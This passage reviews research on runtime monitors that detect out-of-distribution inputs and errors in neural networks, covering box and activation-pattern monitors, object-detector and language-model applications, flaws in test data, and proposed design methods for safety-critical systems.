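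The tutorial credits this improvement to Wu, Falcone and Bensalem's *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), who themselves credit it to an earlier paper by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling. Those three divided each class's feature vectors into clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and drew a box around each cluster.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem added a way to measure how much empty space clustering removes. They divide each side of the single large box into as many intervals as there are data points, then count the cells of the resulting grid that the small boxes touch. In the example with four points, the two small boxes touch 2 of 16 cells, or 12.5%.

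They also built boxes from inputs that the network had misclassified. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes from correct decisions, reports "uncertain" if it falls in both kinds, and rejects it otherwise. Frequent "uncertain" reports mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate its right and wrong decisions well.

Henzinger and colleagues proved two results about warnings. First, the monitor never rejects an input that contributed to its boxes. Second, if the boxes have converged, so that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, every warning means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. The second result is much stronger, but convergence is hard to establish because it concerns all possible inputs from the known classes. On traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes had not converged,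 and Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge them by 10%.

In their experiments, boxes were faster than activation patterns. On MNIST, the box monitor for four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The activation-pattern monitor took 48 and 17 seconds for a single layer, and building it for a layer of 84 neurons ran out of memory (8 GB). They also tested octagons, which are boxes with additional limits on every pair of neurons. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, detected fewer unknown digits than boxes on four layers, and raised more false warnings.

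Henzinger and colleagues point out that the softmax threshold is a box monitor. It checks the output layer against one box per class. Each box limits its class's probability to between the threshold and 1 and puts no limits on the other classes' probabilities. An engineer sets these boxes by hand instead of deriving them from recorded values.

### Reducing false alarms

Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor by Vahid Hashemi and colleagues (2021) that warns only when the number of neurons outside their ranges exceeds a limit. In the earlier example of 100 independent Gaussian neurons, allowing two violations would cut the share of familiar inputs flagged from 24% to about 0.3%. The accepted region is non-convex. If two neurons both have the range −3 to 3 and the monitor allows one violation, it accepts (10,0) and (0,10) but rejects the point halfway between them, (5,5). Because the ranges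 come from means and standard deviations, the monitor is not guaranteed to accept all the training data.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses false alarms caused by small changes in the input, such as slightly different light. Before building the abstraction, Cheng replaces each neuron's recorded value with lower and upper bounds that hold for every change up to a size Δ, either in the pixels or in an earlier layer. For example, a neuron that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ has the value 1 on the input (1,1). If each input can change by up to 0.1, the bounds are 0.7 and 1.3.

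A box monitor then uses the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. An activation-pattern monitor records a 1 if both bounds are above zero, a 0 if neither is, and "don't care" if zero lies between them. The pattern "1, don't care, 0" stands for both 110 and 100, and a BDD stores it by not testing the second bit. The resulting monitor provably never warns about an input that differs from a training input by at most Δ in each value.

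Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that computes waypoints from camera images. The rate of false alarms, meaning warnings raised while the vehicle is within its operational design domain, fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 10 images a second, false alarms would drop from about one every 16 seconds to one every 80. Cheng also found that some monitors raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything, so a low false-alarm rate alone is not a good measure of a monitor's quality.

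The same paper gives each neuron two bits instead of one, which distinguishes four ranges of values (00, 01, 10 and 11). The tutorial notes that this makes Hamming distance harder to interpret. The neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

### Object detectors and language models

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies clustered boxes to Faster R-CNN without retraining it. For each object the detector reports, the monitor takes a feature vector of 1,024 values and checks it against the boxes for the predicted class, which can number in the thousands. These boxes enclose feature vectors and are unrelated to the rectangles the detector draws in the image. Wu, He and colleagues enlarge the boxes until the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution objects, the same setting researchers use for statistical scores.

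BAM accepted fewer unknown objects than VOS, a method that requires retraining and fits one Gaussian distribution per class, in 16 of 18 comparisons across two driving data sets, three versions of the detector and three collections of unknown objects. With one version of the detector trained on KITTI, BAM accepted 1.6% to 5.2% of the unknown objects, and VOS accepted 7.5% to 19.0%. With the same version trained on BDD100K, BAM accepted 31.3% to 47.6%, and VOS accepted 41.9% to 53.6%. The unknown objects came from general photo collections, so these figures may not hold for strange objects on a road.

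The monitor added only 0.3 milliseconds per detection on KITTI. With 7,000 boxes for cars and 1,000 candidate objects in one image, it raised the total time from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, just under the 100-millisecond limit for processing 10 images a second.

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models, to reject questions outside the subject a model had been adapted to. They adapted the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, and built boxes from the values inside these matrices. They widened each side of a box in proportion to the standard deviation of its cluster. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4, a range from 2 to 4 becomes 1.8 to 4.2.

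They also added a loss term to the training that penalises the model when a question and its paraphrase have distant feature vectors, which keeps the boxes small. The table shows the share of questions that each monitor rejected for a model trained on medical exam questions. A good monitor has a low value in the first row and high values in the others.

| Questions | Boxes, new training | Mahalanobis, new training | Boxes, ordinary training | Mahalanobis, ordinary training |
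|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased medical | 3% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Anatomy | 55% | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| Biology | 58% | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| Nutrition | 91% | 35% | 39% | 35% |
| Law | 95% | 96% | 55% | 81% |
| Computer science | 84% | 77% | 54% | 97% |

With ordinary training, the boxes in the table wrongly rejected more medical questions than the Mahalanobis distance and still detected fewer outside questions in four of five subjects. The boxes' advantage in this experiment therefore depends on the new training. The evidence is also limited, with 100 questions per subject, few random seeds and one small model of 0.5 billion parameters.

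### Turning boxes into scores

An ordinary box monitor gives the same warning for a value just outside a box as for one far outside it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with two scores. One counts how many values lie outside their ranges, and the other adds up how far outside they are. Each score is computed for every box, and the lowest result is used. With the two boxes from the earlier example, (2.1, 2) and (2, 8) both have a count of 1, but their distances are 0.1 and 6.

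This method combines the two communities' approaches. Its boxes around recorded values come from formal methods, and for fully connected networks it forms the clusters by comparing activation patterns. Its graded score with an adjustable threshold comes from machine learning. It can also weight the scores for all classes by their softmax probabilities. If an input scores 0 for a class with probability 0.6 and 10 for one with probability 0.4, the weighted score is 4.

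The weighting weakens the original guarantee. Under the plain count, every input that contributed to the boxes for its predicted class scores 0, so the monitor accepts it at any threshold. With weighting, the other classes can raise that input's score above 0, and the monitor could reject it if the threshold is strict.

In return, the weighted count detects more. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the scores on a network trained on ImageNet, with these AUROC values:

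| Score | Clearly different images | Images similar to known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.743 | 0.554 |
| Box count, predicted class only | 0.918 | 0.755 |
| Box count, weighted by class probabilities | 0.951 | 0.786 |
| SCALE, which rescales internal values | 0.965 | 0.814 |

SCALE was better on this network, but on two transformer networks the weighted box count beat all the other tested methods on images similar to known classes. These images are still difficult for boxes too, and on the network in the table, the weighted count accepted 66% of them at the 95% setting.

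## Where the two approaches part, and the design problems the tutorial names

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan end the tutorial by complaining that, despite many good techniques, they see no rigorous method for developing, verifying and validating OoD detectors. They want engineers to collect data in a principled way, make reasonable assumptions about neuron values, and design decision boundaries rigorously, for example by considering several neurons jointly.

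Cheng, Wu and colleagues had already made this complaint in June 2023, in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*. They point out that a monitor is the checker in a safety design, and that many monitors are themselves learned from data, so monitors need even more rigour than the networks they check.

### Whether to assume a distribution

The Z-score monitor assumes Gaussian values, 99.7% of which pass its limit of three standard deviations. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan call this assumption arbitrary and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

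P(|vᵢ − μᵢ| ≥ *k*σᵢ) ≤ 1/*k*²

For *k* = 3, it guarantees only that 88.9% of values pass. To guarantee 99.7%, *k* has to be about 18.

Suppose a neuron responds to a rare feature and has the value 10 on 5% of the training images and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.18. The three-deviation limit is then 7.0, so the monitor warns about every image with the feature, which is 5% of the images rather than the 0.3% that the Gaussian model predicts. The Chebyshev limit is about 40. It causes no false alarms on these images, but it also lets through an input that drives the neuron to 35. A box monitor would set its limit at 10 plus a small margin.

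The problem grows with the number of neurons. With 84 independent Gaussian neurons, the size of one layer in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, about 20% of normal inputs trigger a warning (1 − 0.9973⁸⁴). Widening the limits to 4.1 deviations lowers this to 0.3%. Without the Gaussian assumption, guaranteeing 0.3% by adding up the Chebyshev bounds for all 84 neurons requires a limit of 167 deviations, at which the monitor would hardly ever warn.

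Neurons in a real network are correlated, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide. This is one reason to model their joint distribution, as the tutorial recommends. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan also suggest describing that distribution with more than its mean and variance.

Boxes have another advantage, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan do not discuss, in that engineers can bound the rate of false warnings. If they record *n* values of a neuron and a new image comes from the same source, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 values, so it falls outside the recorded range with a probability of at most 2/(*n* + 1). With 10,000 images and 84 neurons, the probability that a new image triggers a warning is at most 1.7%, whatever the distribution of the values or the correlations between neurons. The engineers must record the values on images that the network was not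 trained on, because its values on training images may be atypical.

Limiting false alarms therefore doesn't require a Gaussian assumption. But these calculations don't show how many bad inputs the monitor lets through; measuring that requires tests on bad inputs.

### What full enclosure guarantees

An auditor can run the recorded data through the monitor to confirm that an abstraction encloses all of it, which makes this guarantee attractive for certification. However, the guarantee covers only recorded data, and a monitor that never warns would also satisfy it.

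The tutorial's simplified monitors also enclose images that the network misclassified, so they are guaranteed not to warn if exactly those images appear again. The original activation-pattern monitor left these images out, but the "comfort zone" that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka defined also includes patterns similar to the recorded ones. The absence of a warning therefore does not show that a recorded image produced the same pattern.

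The tutorial describes one method that uses the errors, from a 2022 paper Yan wrote with other colleagues. The method monitors only neurons that are always above or always below zero for a class, and sets their bounds to limit the influence of wrong predictions. It warns when too many of these neurons have values outside their bounds.

Safety requires a different guarantee from full enclosure, which means that the set *A* of inputs the monitor accepts contains the recorded data. Cheng, Wu and colleagues instead require *A* to lie inside both the ODD and the set of inputs on which the network is certain. They count "uncertain" as a correct output and require the error rate to stay below a fixed limit when the network is certain. Engineers may then only need to show that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below that limit.

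Since a formal proof is difficult, they propose statistical tests. For example, if 2,995 independently drawn accepted images produced no errors, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. Successive video frames are not independent, so a real test would need many more images.

The tests also need a measure of certainty that does not rely on the network's own probabilities, which can be overconfident. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest making small random changes to an image and checking the network's predictions on the altered images. The prediction on the original image must also be correct, because a network can be consistently wrong.

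A monitor that receives only images may be unable to keep *A* inside the ODD. If the ODD is the city of Munich, an ordinary OoD detector is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities. The paper therefore recommends defining the ODD by attributes that engineers can analyse, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. A satellite positioning receiver would be a simpler solution for a geographical limit.

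### Errors in the test data

Engineers need data from outside the ODD to test whether a monitor accepts such inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cite their own experiment as an example of poor data collection, because they used only pictures of clothing as OoD data for their digit classifier. That test shows little about harder cases, such as handwritten letters.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues propose first installing a car's sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature. Owners would use this feature in all reasonable conditions, so a year of data from the fleet would include situations outside the narrower ODD of a later self-driving feature.

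Most researchers use public image collections instead, and these contain errors. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of error in the standard test sets for object detectors, which Wu, He and Cheng had used to evaluate BAM.

First, some images labelled as OoD contain objects from known classes. If the detector correctly finds a car in such an image and the monitor correctly accepts it, the test counts this as a failure. In one set of 1,852 images, 104 contained known objects, 220 in total. These made up about 13% of all detected objects for a detector trained on everyday photographs and 14% for one trained on driving scenes.

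Suppose a monitor accepts 50% of unknown objects and 95% of known ones. If 14% of the objects in the OoD test are known, the measured acceptance rate is 0.86 × 50% + 0.14 × 95%, or about 56%. In the actual data, this error raised the measured rate by 5.6 percentage points for driving scenes and 9.9 points for everyday photographs.

The second error affects the usual 95% threshold, because some of the supposedly familiar images researchers use to set it also contain unknown objects, such as camels. If the detector mistakes a camel for a known class and the monitor flags it, this counts as a false alarm. Suppose 4 of 100 detected objects are unknown and the monitor flags all of them. It may flag only one more object before reaching the 5% limit, so the threshold has to be loose enough to accept 95 of the 96 known objects. A looser threshold also lets more unknown objects pass.

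Wu and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the objects in the driving images and 6% of those in the everyday images are unknown. Only the unknown objects that the detector reports affect the threshold.

Both errors make monitors look worse than they are, so BAM's true acceptance rates for unknown objects are probably lower than its published ones. Wu and colleagues also tested BAM without unusual members of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes, and its acceptance rate for unknown objects fell from 53% to 45%. They recommend reporting results both with and without these outliers. For a car, the results with outliers are more relevant, because the car must still recognize pedestrians in unusual clothes.

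### Training the detector to ignore unknown objects

Wu and colleagues also changed the detector itself. They collected about 2,000 images, which they call proximal OoD data, of objects that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them. They then trained the detector for another 20 rounds on these images and the original training data, treating the unfamiliar objects as background.

They tested the method on two new sets of 1,000 images each, from which they had removed known objects, so they counted every detection as a hallucination. The table shows the number of hallucinations for YOLOv10, a fast object detector trained on BDD-100K driving scenes. The filter is a monitor that measures the distance to the nearest recorded feature vectors.

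| System | Objects similar to known classes | Clearly different images |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 701 | 666 |
| Original detector with filter | 363 | 371 |
| Retrained detector | 133 | 85 |
| Retrained detector with filter | 80 | 47 |

Retraining alone removed 84% of the hallucinations, the filter alone removed 46%, and the two together removed 91%. An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported a combined reduction of 88%. The retrained detector's accuracy on known objects fell by only about one percentage point.

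The method can also correct a specific fault. The original detector often mistook horses for pedestrians, and retraining on 100 images of horses cut these mistakes from over 1,000 to about 300. Even with the filter, a version trained on everyday photographs labelled a monkey on grass as a bird and an offshore drilling platform as a boat.

This approach moves much of the work from monitoring to training. Retraining changes the feature vectors, so engineers have to rebuild any boxes and thresholds. More seriously, the detector may treat a horse as background. A monitor then has no detection to score, and the car may not brake unless another sensor detects the horse. If the detector mistook the horse for a pedestrian, the car would at least brake. Yet missing the horse counts as a success when the measure is the number of hallucinations.

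### Which layer to watch

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan acknowledge that most of the methods they present give no guidance on which layer to monitor. Activation-pattern monitors usually watch a layer near the output, whereas PLUM uses an earlier one to avoid losing information.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, compared layers in CenterPoint, which detects road users in three-dimensional laser scans. Their monitor predicts whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor ahead of the car. It summarises each channel of a layer by five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network trained on labelled misses then evaluates these summaries over four frames.

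In this table, the false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss that trigger a warning when the monitor catches 95% of the frames with a miss. The neck is the latest of the three points they tested.

| Source of the features | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early block | 0.661 | 83.8% |
| Middle block | 0.694 | 80.5% |
| Neck | 0.637 | 89.8% |
| Early and middle blocks | 0.704 | 75.9% |
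| All three | 0.692 | 82.7% |

Of the three blocks, the neck did worst, and adding it to the other two lowered the AUROC. Using four frames instead of one raised the best combination's AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704, so the choice of layer mattered more than the number of frames. Using the detector's highest confidence score as the predictor gave an AUROC of only 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more confident detections.

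Even the best combination is far from usable on its own. In 1,000 frames, about 152 contain a miss. The monitor catches about 145 of these but also raises about 643 false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence.

The result comes from one detector and one data set, though an earlier study by Yatbaz and others, which used two detectors on two data sets, also found early layers better than the final one. The result also concerns missed objects rather than wrong classes. An early layer may retain traces of an object that later layers have lost, but a late layer may still be best for detecting a wrong class. Researchers would have to test the same monitor at every layer, separately for missed objects, wrong classes and unknown objects, to settle this.

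TRIM also doesn't need a definition of OoD, because it learns from the detector's errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a similar camera monitor, trained to predict missed people directly instead of estimating risk from how unfamiliar the input is. Both approaches need labelled examples of misses.

### How much of a design method exists

Later work supplies parts of the method that the tutorial calls for. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists 16 monitoring methods and matches the main types to three problems: errors on familiar inputs, OoD inputs and deliberate attacks. It concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks and calls for combinations. The paper helps an engineer choose candidate monitors, but it does not explain how to set a threshold or show that a combination is safe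 enough.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) go further. They place OoD detection in every stage of development, from specification to operation, and link it to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. They want measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector". For the data, they require complete coverage of the ODD, no OoD examples in the training set, accurate processing and a suitable balance between classes. Data sets can easily fail the second condition, as with the camels in supposedly familiar images.

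Hodge and colleagues also warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under black ones, although a general OoD detector might flag the black ceilings. They leave each project to set the actual limits, and say that the field still has no standard for metrics and, outside image analysis, no common benchmarks.

Dario and colleagues make the most concrete proposal, having tested three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is inside the ODD. The second checks four properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training data. The third looks for signs of error in the network itself, using boxes around values from the last layer before the output. Under this scheme, most of the tutorial's monitors are of the third kind, so researchers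 should judge them by the errors they catch rather than by the OoD inputs they detect.

The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The table scales the results to 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate that Cheng, Wu and colleagues want engineers to limit.

| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
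|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 40 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and boxes | 74 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject almost half of the errors. But the monitors also reject 39% of the correct results, and the error rate among accepted images falls by only 2.5 percentage points. On these images, the image-property monitor did little better than rejecting images at random.

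The image-property monitor was much more useful on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of the images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the boxes caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. This supports using different monitors for different threats, although the image-property monitor also rejected many mildly degraded images that the detector handled correctly.

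Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems. They also call for principled ways to collect data that represent the threats each monitor is meant to detect, which was the tutorial's first requirement.
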